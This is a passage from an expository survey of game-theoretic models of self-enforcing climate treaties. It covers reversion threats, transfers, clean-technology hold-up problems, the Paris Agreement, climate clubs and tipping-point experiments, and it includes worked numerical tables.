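aᵝKᵞ − c × stock

The exponents β and γ lie between 0 and 1, so capital makes each unit of emissions more productive. If β and γ add up to 1, a country's emissions grow at the same rate as its capital, both under business as usual and under the efficient plan. Efficient emissions are then a constant fraction of business-as-usual emissions. A country's sacrifice grows at the rate of its own economy, while its reward comes from other countries' cuts and grows at the rate of their economies.

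An example with two countries shows the consequence. Suppose each tonne harms both equally, β and γ are both 1/2, and δ is 0.95. The efficient plan cuts each country's emissions to a quarter of business as usual, and each country gains three times as much from the other's cuts as the other loses by making them. The fast country starts with half the slow country's capital and grows by 4% a year, while the slow country grows by 2%. In the table, one unit is the slow country's sacrifice in the first year. The fast country's reward is the slow country's cuts the next year, discounted by one year.

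| Year | Fast country's sacrifice | Its reward for complying | Value of its cuts to the slow country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| 91 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 53.2 |
| 150 | 179 | 57 | 538 |

In year 91 the fast country would give up more by complying than it would gain, so it breaks the treaty. The slow country can foresee this, so it has no reason to comply in year 91 either. The fast country then has no reason to comply in year 90, and the same argument applies to every earlier year, back to the first. More patience would hardly help, because raising δ to the model's limit of about 0.96 here would delay the breach by only one year. Above that limit, the growing payoffs add up to infinity.

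Dutta and Radner prove that the reversion threat fails in this way for any treaty that cuts emissions by fixed percentages, whatever the discount factor and the initial capital. The proof requires one country to grow faster than all the others forever. In the example, the threat would still work if the two growth rates converged before the faster-growing country had about 2.9 times the capital of the slower-growing one.

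### Paying the fast country to comply

The last column of the table shows why payments can succeed where the threat fails. As the fast country's cuts become more expensive, their value to the slow country rises at the same rate. In year 91 they cost the fast country 17.7 and save the slow country 53.2. A payment of 20 would more than cover the fast country's cost and leave the slow country well ahead, even after its own sacrifice of 6.

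In the scheme Dutta and Radner propose, an international agency observes countries' emissions for the period, then collects money from some countries and pays it to others. Each year it pays out exactly what it collects. Because the money is due after the recipient has made its cuts, a donor is tempted to keep it. But if any country withholds its contribution or exceeds its emissions limit, the payments stop and all countries return to business as usual, so the donor would lose the benefit of all future cuts.

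Because money can move between countries, one condition for the whole group replaces a separate condition for each country. The treaty holds if the countries' combined gain from continuing it exceeds their combined gain from one year of cheating. Dutta and Radner show that countries always meet this condition if they are patient enough, and that donors and recipients both do better than under business as usual. A treaty with smaller cuts can hold in the same way, possibly even if countries are less patient.

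By year 200 in the example, the payment needed to cover the gap between the fast country's sacrifice and its reward would be about five times the slow country's entire income. The slow country would be willing in principle to pay this only because the model lets damage exceed income. Dutta and Radner warn that both damage and promised aid can grow to unrealistic levels, and they expect the model to be a reasonable guide only for the medium term. Over a few decades, its logic resembles existing practice. A referee pointed out that the Clean Development Mechanism, a part of the Kyoto Protocol that paid for emission cuts in developing countries, had already transferred more than $26 billion to nations such as China and India.

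### When each tonne does more harm than the last

In the growth model, damage is still proportional to the stock. If damage rises faster than that, the efficient emission rate falls as the stock builds up. The treaty must then require deeper cuts over time, which makes cheating more tempting.

*Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation* (Mason, Polasky and Tarui, 2016) studied a treaty of this kind. A country that emits x when the stock is S receives ax − bx² − cS − dS², so each extra unit of emissions brings less benefit than the last, and each extra unit of stock does more damage. The paper adapted a two-stage punishment from earlier work on shared resources, including *Cooperation in the commons* (Polasky, Tarui and colleagues, 2006). Someone who harvests a shared resource can limit their losses from punishment by quitting, but a country has no such limit because it cannot escape the climate.

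If a country exceeds its limit, the treaty gives it a very low limit for the next year, possibly zero, and the other countries share the emissions it gives up. World emissions stay at the efficient level for the current stock. A year later all countries return to their efficient limits. The treaty is self-enforcing if

- no country gains by exceeding its normal limit,
- a punished country gains nothing by refusing its punishment, and
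- no other country gains by departing from its part in that punishment.

These conditions must hold at every stock the countries could reach, including stocks that only cheating would produce, whereas in the proportional model one check would be enough. Mason and colleagues prove that if the punished country accepts a fixed limit below the efficient level, the other two conditions hold as well. A country under punishment has the tightest limit and therefore the most to gain by ignoring it. Because the stock cannot exceed some maximum, this remaining condition needs checking only at the lowest stock, the highest stock and any stock between them where the temptation to cheat peaks.

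One of their examples has four countries, a δ of 0.99 and a stock that decays by 1% a year. Under the efficient plan, the stock settles at 3.45, and the highest possible stock is 8. Solving the example at three stock levels gives the following results, with gains as a percentage of the most a country can earn from emissions in a year.

| Stock | Treaty limit, compared with what a cheater would emit | Gain from one year of cheating | Gain from accepting a year at zero instead of refusing it |
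|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4% lower | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3.45 | 11% lower | 1% | 4% |
| 8 | 20% lower | 4% | 5% |

The gain from cheating is about eight times as large at the long-run stock as it is near zero, but it is still tiny compared with the punishment, which takes away nearly a full year's benefit. Getting the cheater to accept the punishment is harder than deterring the cheating. A country that refuses can emit now and face the same punishment a year later. A patient country gains little from this delay, and the damage from its own extra emissions makes accepting the better choice. That damage is greater when the stock is high. For the same reason, Mason and colleagues find cases in which a treaty fails at low concentrations of greenhouse gases but becomes self-enforcing at higher ones.

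### Simulations with climate numbers

For the climate, Mason and colleagues assume that 64% of each tonne emitted stays in the air at first and that 0.83% of the excess over the pre-industrial level then decays each year. The stock starts at its 1995 level of 787 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 613 billion before industrialisation. Most runs have six identical countries. The result depends strongly on how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises compared with the damage from the stock, and published estimates of this ratio range from about 12,000 to 184,000.

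When the ratio is low, damage is steep and the efficient plan requires such deep cuts that the scheme works only for a narrow range of discount factors. When the ratio is too high, the scheme can fail because countries gain little by cooperating. At a discount rate of 1%, the scheme never works with more than eight countries. This limit may matter less than it seems, because China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States together produced nearly 70% of carbon dioxide emissions.

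Greater patience can also make the treaty unenforceable. In one set of runs with hypothetical numbers, the scheme fails if the discount factor δ is below 0.96, works at somewhat higher values, and fails again as δ approaches 1. More patient countries care more about future punishment, but the efficient plan also gives more weight to future damage and so requires deeper cuts. Near δ = 1 the second effect is stronger. If damage rises steeply, the low discount rates that some economists recommend for climate policy therefore imply cuts too deep for this punishment to enforce.

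In another example, four unequal countries use transfers to split the total payoff equally. All four comply at a discount rate of 2.5%, but at 10%, the two that the stock harms least relative to their costs of cutting emissions would break the treaty.

These failures apply to one simple punishment. Mason and colleagues did not search for the harshest credible punishment, which depends on the stock in a complicated way, so efficient treaties among more than eight countries might still be possible. The eight-country limit does show that results from the proportional model, where the required patience need not depend on the number of countries, do not carry over automatically.

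### Cooperation that nobody can take back

A country that has scrapped its coal plants can't easily rebuild them to punish a cheater. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two players who can each raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Its examples include disarmament and installing costly equipment to reduce pollution.

When cooperation is irreversible, neither player can withdraw past cooperation, whether to cheat or to punish the other for cheating. A player that skips a promised increase can therefore lose only the other's future increases. For this threat to deter cheating, there must always be another increase to come, so cooperation rises forever without reaching its limit.

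In their main example, a player with cooperation level c whose partner chooses c′ receives c′ − c²/2 per period. Both do best together at a level of 1. If they could reverse their choices, the reversion threat would sustain that level from the first period for any δ of at least 1/2. With irreversible choices, a player that skips an increase saves its cost in every period from now on and loses the partner's next increase from the following period on. The two balance when

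δ × next increase = half the rise in c² from the current increase

With δ = 0.8, cooperation in the best equilibrium starts at 0.40 and rises to 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. It reaches 0.69 in the tenth period and approaches 0.80. It cannot go higher because, once c exceeds δ, each increase is worthwhile only if the next one is larger. The increases would then keep growing, and cooperation would overshoot the efficient level.

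Lockwood and Thomas prove that cooperation stops short of the efficient level whenever payoffs change smoothly, however patient the players are. Near that level, a joint increase brings almost no net gain, while a player who skips its share still saves one unit of cost per unit of cooperation withheld. The resulting loss can be small. At a cooperation level of 0.80, each player gets 0.48 per period, compared with 0.50 at the efficient level, and the loss disappears as δ approaches 1.

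The result changes if each unit of cooperation brings the same net gain up to the efficient level and none beyond it. Cooperation then approaches the efficient level when δ is above a critical value, and the players do not cooperate when δ is below it. A treaty whose gains stop at a sharp limit, such as the completion of a joint project, may therefore get closer to its goal than one with steadily diminishing returns.

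### Dutta's condition for games with a changing state

The harm from greenhouse gases can be irreversible even if a country can reverse its decision to limit emissions. Folk theorems for repeated games assume that every period offers the same possibilities, and a stock that grows with each breach violates this assumption. Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) extended the result to games in which the players' actions change a state, such as a stock of fish or of pollution, that affects later payoffs.

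Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, explain the condition the extension needs. As δ approaches 1, the average payoffs the players can achieve, and the lowest average to which the others can hold each player, must not depend on the starting state. This holds if no single player can prevent the game from moving from any state to any other. A breach then has only a temporary effect on what is possible, and the players can choose later rewards and punishments as freely as in a repeated game.

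To show what goes wrong without the condition, Fudenberg and Yamamoto describe a game whose first period leads to a state that never changes again. If nothing the players do afterwards matters, they will play the first period as a one-off game, however patient they are. A breach that gave one country a permanent lead, as some people fear in an AI race, could have a similar effect.

A decaying stock passes Dutta's test, and a purely cumulative one can fail it. Suppose a country inherits a stock S that does damage cS in the first year. Averaged over the whole future, the damage per year from that inherited stock is

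cS × (1 − δ)/(1 − δσ)

For a pollutant with the persistence of methane (σ = 0.92), this is 11% of cS at δ = 0.99 and about 1% at δ = 0.999, so the starting stock has little effect on the payoff of a patient enough country. If σ = 1, the average is cS at every discount factor, so the starting stock affects a country's payoff permanently. Countries can undo the difference only by removing the pollutant.

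A treaty can still work in a game that fails the test, but Dutta's theorem no longer guarantees it. With proportional damage, Dutta and Radner's efficient treaty works even if σ = 1. *A folk theorem for stochastic games* (2015) proves another theorem, for games in which the state changes slowly compared with how often players act, and lets the sustainable payoffs depend on the starting state. This theorem fits carbon dioxide better, since governments can respond within a year or two to a stock that takes decades to change much.

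### Spending a fixed budget

An example with ten identical countries and a stock that never fades shows how incentives change as a fixed emissions budget is used up. Each country's annual benefit from emitting a is a − a²/2, and δ is 0.95. Emissions within the budget do no harm. Each unit beyond it does lifetime damage of 0.1 to every country, or 1 in total, which equals a country's marginal benefit from emissions when it emits nothing.

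Under the efficient plan, each country reduces its emissions gradually, so that the benefit of the last unit it emits rises by about 5% a year, and stops emitting when the budget is used up. If one country cheats, all ten return to business as usual from the following year, which here means emitting 0.9 to 1 unit each. The table gives approximate values for a country that considers cheating at different times.

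| Years until the treaty's budget is spent | Each country's limit | Gain from cheating this year | Later loss, in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 7.7 |

Over the last thirty years of the budget, the gain from cheating increases nearly twentyfold, while the loss almost doubles. The treaty is therefore most fragile when countries must stop emitting completely. Even then, the loss is 19 times the gain, and compliance after the budget is spent requires a δ of only 1/2. The threat still works because the other countries can always resume emitting and each extra tonne does more harm.

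On the example's efficient path, countries would immediately cut emissions by more than half, and the current carbon budget for 1.5°C would last about twelve years. That puts them close to the middle row.

Milder punishments stop working sooner. If the treaty takes away a cheater's emissions for only one year, as in the scheme of Mason and colleagues, the punishment weakens as every limit approaches zero. In the example, a country that cheated in the last six years would gain overall even if it accepted this punishment. The treaty would then need either a longer return to business as usual or a penalty that does not depend on emission limits, such as the loss of trade.

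Once the budget is used up, each year of business as usual permanently adds 9 units or more to the stock. If the other countries later forgive the cheater, they cannot resume the old treaty, because its budget no longer exists. They therefore have a strong reason to call off the punishment before it begins.

Clean infrastructure could also weaken the threat, because a country that has closed its last fossil-fuel plants cannot quickly go back to emitting 0.9 units a year. It cannot cheat quickly either, so the remaining temptation is to delay closing those plants. By Lockwood and Thomas's reasoning, countries would then close them in small steps, each waiting for the others, while the remainder of a fixed emissions budget keeps shrinking.

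The example also assumes that damage rises steadily beyond the budget. If most of the harm came instead from crossing a catastrophic threshold, emissions after the crossing would add little harm, so a threat to resume them would deter nobody.

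## 2012–2026: clean technology, treaty length and the Paris Agreement

In most of the treaty models so far, a country cuts its emissions by giving up income. In practice, it can also invest in clean technology such as wind farms, which makes later cuts less expensive. From about 2010, Harstad studied climate treaties among countries that choose both their investments and their emissions. The results concern how long a treaty should last, how many countries will join and whether they will comply.

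Harstad's 2024 chapter puts this work into one framework. In each period a country first invests in clean energy and then decides how much fossil fuel to burn. Its energy use y is the sum of its emissions and its clean capacity. Its payoff for the period is

−b(Y − y)²/2 − damage from the stock − cost of investment

Here Y is the energy the country would use if energy were free and harmless, and b determines how fast the country's loss grows as its energy use falls below Y. The treaty limits emissions but leaves investment to each government, as Kyoto did. Outsiders could hardly verify everything a country spends on new technology.

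### The hold-up problem

Take three countries that would each like to use 10 units of energy, with b = 1. Clean capacity costs 1 per unit, and a pollution stock of G does damage of G²/2 to each country. There is one period, and the stock starts at zero.

Suppose the countries build their capacity before they negotiate emission caps. Negotiators choose the caps that are best for all three given that capacity, and these caps give every country the same energy use. If country A pays for one extra unit of capacity before the talks, its own cap falls by 0.7 units and the other two caps rise by 0.3 each, so every country, including A, can use only 0.3 units more energy.

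This is the hold-up problem. A country that invests before a negotiation can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more. Governments that foresee this invest less. The table gives each country's costs, so each country prefers a lower number.

| Arrangement | Loss from using less energy | Climate damage | Investment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 7.33 | 11.33 |
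| Caps negotiated after investing | 4.50 | 0.50 | 6.67 | 11.67 |
| Caps negotiated before investing | 0.50 | 0.06 | 8.89 | 9.44 |

The late treaty halves total emissions, from 2 units to 1, but leaves every country slightly worse off than it would be with no treaty. Countries invest less than they would without a treaty because each expects the talks to deal with most of the pollution, which makes its own wind farms less valuable. They would still sign, because once they have built only 6.67 units each, going without a treaty would cost them 12.92. With two countries instead of three, the late treaty would leave their costs the same as with no treaty.

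Harstad's *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* shows that short treaties can also be worse than none when the game lasts many periods. There is little evidence that this happens in practice. The 2024 chapter cites a 2008 *New York Times* report that leaders seeking concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. This shows that negotiators use the argument, but not that any country built less renewable energy capacity because it expected others to use the argument against it.

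### How long a treaty should last

Negotiating caps before countries invest solves the problem in the example, because a country with a fixed cap keeps all the energy it builds. Over many periods, the problem returns whenever a treaty is about to expire.

Suppose 90% of clean equipment survives from one year to the next, δ is 0.95 and there are ten countries. In the middle of a treaty, a country that builds one unit this year can build 0.9 fewer units next year. That saves 0.855 in today's value, so the unit's net cost is about 0.15. In the treaty's last year, the country expects the next negotiation to spread the benefit of the surviving equipment over all ten countries, so it counts on only a tenth of the saving and the net cost rises to 0.91.

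Harstad (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, concludes that caps should tighten as a treaty nears its end, and that a short treaty should be stricter than a long one. A tight cap makes energy scarce, which gives countries a reason to build more energy capacity of their own.

Such caps are tighter than anyone wants once the equipment is in place, so the countries will agree to relax them. In this model, the prospect of renegotiation encourages investment, because a country with little clean energy badly needs a higher cap and gets poor terms. It invests beforehand to avoid that position. With the right initial caps, renegotiation leads to efficient investment and efficient emissions. Governments would repeatedly promise deep cuts and then soften them. The result depends on the old caps remaining in force until everyone agrees to change them, and Canada's exit from Kyoto showed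 how easily a country can escape a cap.

A treaty that never expired would avoid the hold-up problem, but nobody knows what the caps should be several decades from now. The carbon budget, for example, has been revised repeatedly. The best treaty length is shorter when the future is more uncertain and longer when clean equipment is expensive and durable. Kyoto's two commitment periods lasted five and eight years.

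### How the hold-up problem can enlarge a treaty

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that the hold-up problem can increase participation in a treaty. In their model, a treaty that covers both emissions and investment has the familiar limit of three members, but many more countries may join if it covers only emissions and the members also choose how long it lasts.

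Suppose twenty countries are expected to sign a long treaty and one stays out. The other nineteen can sign a long treaty without it, or sign a short one and expect it to join in the next round. If they choose the short treaty, they will invest little in clean technology in the meantime because new talks are coming. The absent country then suffers from their higher emissions, so it does better to join at once. The threat of a short treaty is credible because the nineteen benefit from choosing it. In Chander's approach, by contrast, the remaining members have to dissolve a treaty they would rather keep.

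Two things limit how large a coalition this mechanism can sustain. In a very large coalition, the other members would rather sign the long treaty without one missing country than go through a period of low investment. And if clean energy is expensive, countries would build little of it anyway, so none of them fears losing that investment. Harstad's chapter gives a formula for the maximum number of members under each limit, and the smaller result is the size of the largest stable treaty. The table applies the formulas with a yearly δ of 0.95. Its first column compares how fast the cost of clean capacity rises with how fast the cost of using less energy rises.

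| Cost ratio | Largest treaty if the shortest possible treaty lasts one year | If it lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 13 |
| 1 | 41 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

Large treaties depend on how quickly the members can replace a short treaty. Members are much less willing to wait for the missing country if the wait is five years. Smaller treaties are also equilibria in this model, so a large one forms only if countries expect it to.

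Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a second kind of clean technology that countries can build quickly. Countries do not underinvest in this technology before a negotiation, because they can build it afterwards. If it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and large treaties are not feasible. Solar panels may be closer to this case than dams or nuclear plants. If so, cheaper solar power would cut emissions but also remove one reason to join a treaty.

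### Technology that makes a promise easier to keep

All these results assume that countries keep the caps they sign. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019) drop that assumption in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* and ask what the best treaty is when countries are too impatient to sustain the efficient one.

A country with plenty of renewable energy gains less from burning extra fuel, so the best treaty makes countries build more renewable capacity than would otherwise be efficient. It also makes them build less drilling equipment, because that equipment raises the gain from burning fuel. More controversially, it limits adaptation such as sea walls, because a country that has protected itself has less reason to restrain its emissions.

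Countries that suffer least from climate change are the most tempted to cheat, so they should invest the most in clean energy. Negotiators usually offer reluctant countries easier terms to persuade them to join, but Harstad and colleagues argue that a country must also prefer complying to cheating undetected for a time. When countries differ, technology transfers may be necessary to get the reluctant ones to comply.

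In their next paper, *Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2021), Harstad, Lancia and Russo work out how patient countries must be. A country can now cheat by investing too little or by emitting too much. The reversion threat sustains the efficient treaty only if δ is at least (b − k)/2b to deter underinvestment and at least k/(b + 2k) to deter excess emissions, where b is as before and k determines how fast the cost of investment rises.

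| k/b | δ needed to protect investment | δ needed to protect emission limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.444 |

As clean technology becomes too expensive to use, the last column approaches 1/2, the threshold in the simple model without technology. At best, clean technology halves the patience required.

If countries are less patient than that, the remedy depends on the cost of clean technology. When it is expensive, the treaty should let emissions rise but keep investment in the technology at its original level, even though countries that burn more fuel would choose to invest less. When it is cheap, the treaty should limit investment and punish countries that exceed the limit, because a country with abundant clean energy would not burn much extra fuel in response to another country's breach, which weakens its threat to do so.

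A treaty that sets carbon taxes and subsidies instead of quantities avoids the second distortion. If one government stops supporting clean energy, firms elsewhere expect the treaty to collapse and carbon taxes to fall, so they cut their own investment at once. This punishes the cheater sooner, and only the last column of the table matters. At k/b = 0.25, the required δ falls from 0.375 to 0.167. But firms also react to false alarms, cutting investment when nobody has cheated.

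Governments may not often need any of this. At a yearly δ of 0.97, even the 0.375 in the table allows a delay of 32 years before the others respond. The case for distorting investment therefore depends on governments being far less patient than climate economists usually assume. Harstad and colleagues take that view, and say the discount factors that folk theorems require are unrealistic for international agreements.

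### Paris: wide membership and shallow cuts

Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, summarises Kyoto as committing 37 countries to legally binding cuts of 5% on average. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country makes a pledge, but each government writes its own and submits a new one every five years, which should go further than the last. Governments must report their progress but face no penalty for missing a target.

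A country free to choose its own pledge might promise only what it would have done anyway. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, another of Harstad's papers, models such negotiations. If a government is unsure whether the others will accept or ratify the agreement, it may pledge somewhat more to reduce the risk that the agreement fails. It then acts as if it gave the other members' payoffs a weight w between 0 and 1, where w = 1 corresponds to full cooperation among the members.

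A lower w means a given group of countries cuts less, but smaller cuts also make membership less burdensome, so more countries can join. The largest stable treaty has 1 + 2/w members. In Barrett's ten-country example, three countries join when w = 1, and each cuts 120 units. When w = 2/9, all ten join and each still cuts 120 units, because every member takes more beneficiaries into account. The treaty then secures 40% of the possible gain, up from 12%. Compliance also requires less patience, with the required δ falling from 1/2 to 1/9.

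Lowering ambition further would only reduce the gain. At w = 0.1, the same ten countries would join, and the treaty would secure 19% of the possible gain. A shallower treaty is better only if it attracts countries that would otherwise stay out.

Harstad uses this condition to explain the change from Kyoto to Paris. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, emerging economies became too important to leave out, while some of Kyoto's original members became unwilling to commit again. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since nobody has measured w for either treaty.

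The pledges so far fall well short of the agreement's goals. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments carried out all their pledges, and 2.8°C under the policies then in force. The pledges would bring emissions in 2035 about 15% below their 2019 level. Limiting warming to 2°C would require a 35% cut, and limiting it to 1.5°C would require a 55% cut. By the end of September 2025, seven months after the original deadline, only about a third of the parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035.

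The United States has left the agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and it rejoined in February 2021. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026 after the required year's notice. That month his administration also announced that it would leave the 1992 climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

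During the first absence the other parties kept the agreement going, as Kyoto's members had done, instead of dropping their own pledges.

### Climate clubs and the European border charge

Harstad doubts that either design is enough and looks for ways to make staying out less attractive. Governments find large payments to other countries politically difficult, and sanctions tend to be costly for the countries that impose them. The remaining option is to limit outsiders' access to markets, as the Montreal Protocol had already done.

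William Nordhaus developed a version for the climate in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 regions with target prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and tariffs of up to 10%. No club was stable without a tariff. At a target price of $25, nearly every region joined when the tariff was a few per cent, and at $50 a tariff of about 5% still achieved most of the possible gain. At $100, even the highest tariffs fell well short of the possible gain.

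Members must be willing to charge the tariff. In Nordhaus's model they are, because a modest tariff benefits a large importer by lowering the price it pays foreign suppliers. But the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. If outsiders imposed their own tariffs, members would lose exports and could lose more overall than they gained from charging the tariff. A club that starts with few members is especially vulnerable to retaliation because most of its trade is with outsiders.

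Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's more recent *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a club of this kind could achieve between a third and two-thirds of the efficient reduction in emissions, depending on which countries start it. Taxing the carbon in imports regardless of membership achieved little in their model.

The European Union's border charge is of this second type. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe an amount based on the emissions from making the goods and the price of European emission permits, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This gives other governments a reason to tax their exporters' emissions and keep the revenue. The charge puts little pressure on a country that sells few of these goods to Europe, however high its total emissions are. It has not yet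 raised any money, because the certificates that importers need for their 2026 purchases only go on sale in February 2027.

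## 2012–2026: tipping points and laboratory tests

Treaties need penalties such as trade restrictions because a country's emissions do too little damage to that country to restrain it. That could change near a tipping point, a level of accumulated emissions beyond which the climate shifts abruptly, for example through the loss of a polar ice sheet. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed that if countries know exactly where the tipping point is, and crossing it would be bad enough, they can keep to the efficient limit without punishing anyone.

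### A known threshold

Barrett starts with the payoff from his membership game, bQ − cq²/2, and subtracts a catastrophic loss X from every country if total cuts fall short of a threshold. His example has twenty countries, b = c = 1, and a threshold of 600. Without the threshold, a country acting alone would cut 1 unit, and the twenty together would do best to cut 20 each. To avoid the catastrophe, they must cut 30 each.

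If X is 500, one country's payoffs are as follows.

| | It cuts 30 | It cuts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **The other 19 cut 30 each** | 150 | 70.5 |
| **The other 19 cut 1 each** | −901 | −480.5 |

If the others do their part, a country would save 449.5 in costs by cheating but trigger a loss of 500, so it complies. If the others do nothing, it can't prevent the catastrophe alone, so it does nothing either. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and every country prefers the first. In this coordination game, countries need only expect each other to choose the better equilibrium. A treaty can create that expectation by setting each country's target.

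The threat is also more credible than a threat to resume emitting, because the loss is physical and the parties can't agree to cancel it after a breach.

A known threshold even removes the participation problem. If one country leaves, the other nineteen can reduce their cuts slightly, to about 567 in total, which leaves 33 units for the outsider. The outsider would rather cut those 33 units than suffer the catastrophe, but its payoff is then 68 instead of the 150 it had as a member. The nineteen gain a little by reducing their cuts, so they have no reason not to do it. Barrett assumes that members can commit to their cuts before the outsider chooses its own. Without the catastrophe, a treaty with the same payoffs would have only three members.

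All this requires the catastrophe to cause each country a large loss, X. In Barrett's example, the twenty countries together would want to avoid the catastrophe if X is at least 50, but a single country has reason to comply only if X is at least 420.5. If X is 200, a country that cheated would get a payoff of 370.5 instead of 150, and Barrett finds that no treaty would avert the catastrophe. The thresholds differ because emission cuts also slow gradual warming, and most of that benefit goes to other countries. If the catastrophe were the only reason to cut, both thresholds would be 450.

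### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Uncertainty about the size of the loss, X, changes little. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, a country that cares only about its average payoff behaves as if X were 500, and a small shortfall still triggers the full loss.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens that link. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 590 and 610, the countries must cut 610 units, or 30.5 each, to be safe. With X at 500, they would all still like to do so. But the last unit a country cuts reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 25 to that country. Slower warming adds 1, for a total benefit of 26, while the unit costs about 30.

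A country therefore raises its payoff from 145 to 155 by cutting 26, although the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 22.5%. If all twenty countries do the same, they cut only 520 in total and the catastrophe is certain.

The safe outcome is an equilibrium only if the loss divided by the width of the range is at least the net cost of a country's last unit of cuts. The table shows the results of applying this rule to wider ranges.

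| Where the threshold lies | Loss that makes certain safety worthwhile for all countries together | Loss that stops a single country from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |

Barrett's figures for the last column are higher under uncertainty, starting at 8,703 for the range from 590 to 610. They depend on the top of the range but not on its width, so they overstate the effect of a little uncertainty. The numbers above come from directly checking what one country gains by cutting less. Barrett concludes that as uncertainty grows, countries have more reason to want a safe limit than to keep to one, and this still holds for wide ranges.

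Barrett cites a 2009 estimate that the large polar ice sheets have a critical threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which is a very wide range. The concentration has recently risen by about 2.6 parts per million a year. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, a year of global emissions would raise the chance of crossing it by only 1.3 percentage points, and no single country's share of that increase would be large enough to deter it from emitting.

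The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite if the probability of disasters does not fall fast enough as their severity increases. Barrett points out that countries would then need no treaty, because each would do all it could regardless of the others. This exception assumes that there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, which Barrett considers a strong assumption and excludes from his own model.

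### Threshold games with students

An experiment published in 2008 by Manfred Milinski and colleagues had suggested that groups often fail to reach a threshold even when they know where it is. Six players received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below €120, each player had a 90% chance of losing all their remaining money. If everyone paid €2 every round, each player would keep €20, while a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €4 if the group missed the target. Only five of the ten groups reached it. Barrett attributes the failures mainly to the rule that players could not communicate, a restriction governments do not face.

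For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

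If everyone bought 15 chips, each student ended the game with €12.50. If nobody bought any, each lost €4, which came out of a separate €20 payment.

Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When a computerised spinning wheel set the loss at random between €10 and €20, all ten did. When the wheel set the threshold at random between 100 and 200 chips, no group bought enough to be sure of avoiding the loss. A few bought enough to have a chance, but the threshold drawn was higher than their total. The result was the same when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

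Both failures with a known threshold happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Only 2 of the 200 students who knew the threshold did this, but at that rate a group of 190 would include at least one such student about 85% of the time. The students all chose at once, so they could not make up a shortfall, but governments might notice one early enough to do so.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges, each with 100 new students. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of ten chips, a €1 chip reduces a player's risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth €1.50, and the player also gets €0.05 back. With a range of twenty chips, the total return is only €0.80. A chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than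 about 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Buyer's return on a €1 chip | Chips needed to be safe | Average bought | Groups that were safe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
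| 100–200 | €0.20 | 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that were not safe still had a 30 to 80% chance of avoiding the loss, while no group in the third row had any chance. The change comes where the theory predicts. Beyond that point, self-interested players would have contributed nothing, but the students did not stop contributing altogether, and many bought only their ten cheap chips.

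With the widest range, groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and bought 77. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this with climate negotiations, in which countries agree on a goal and then pledge less than it requires. The resemblance is weak evidence about the cause, because countries would also pledge too little if there were no tipping point.

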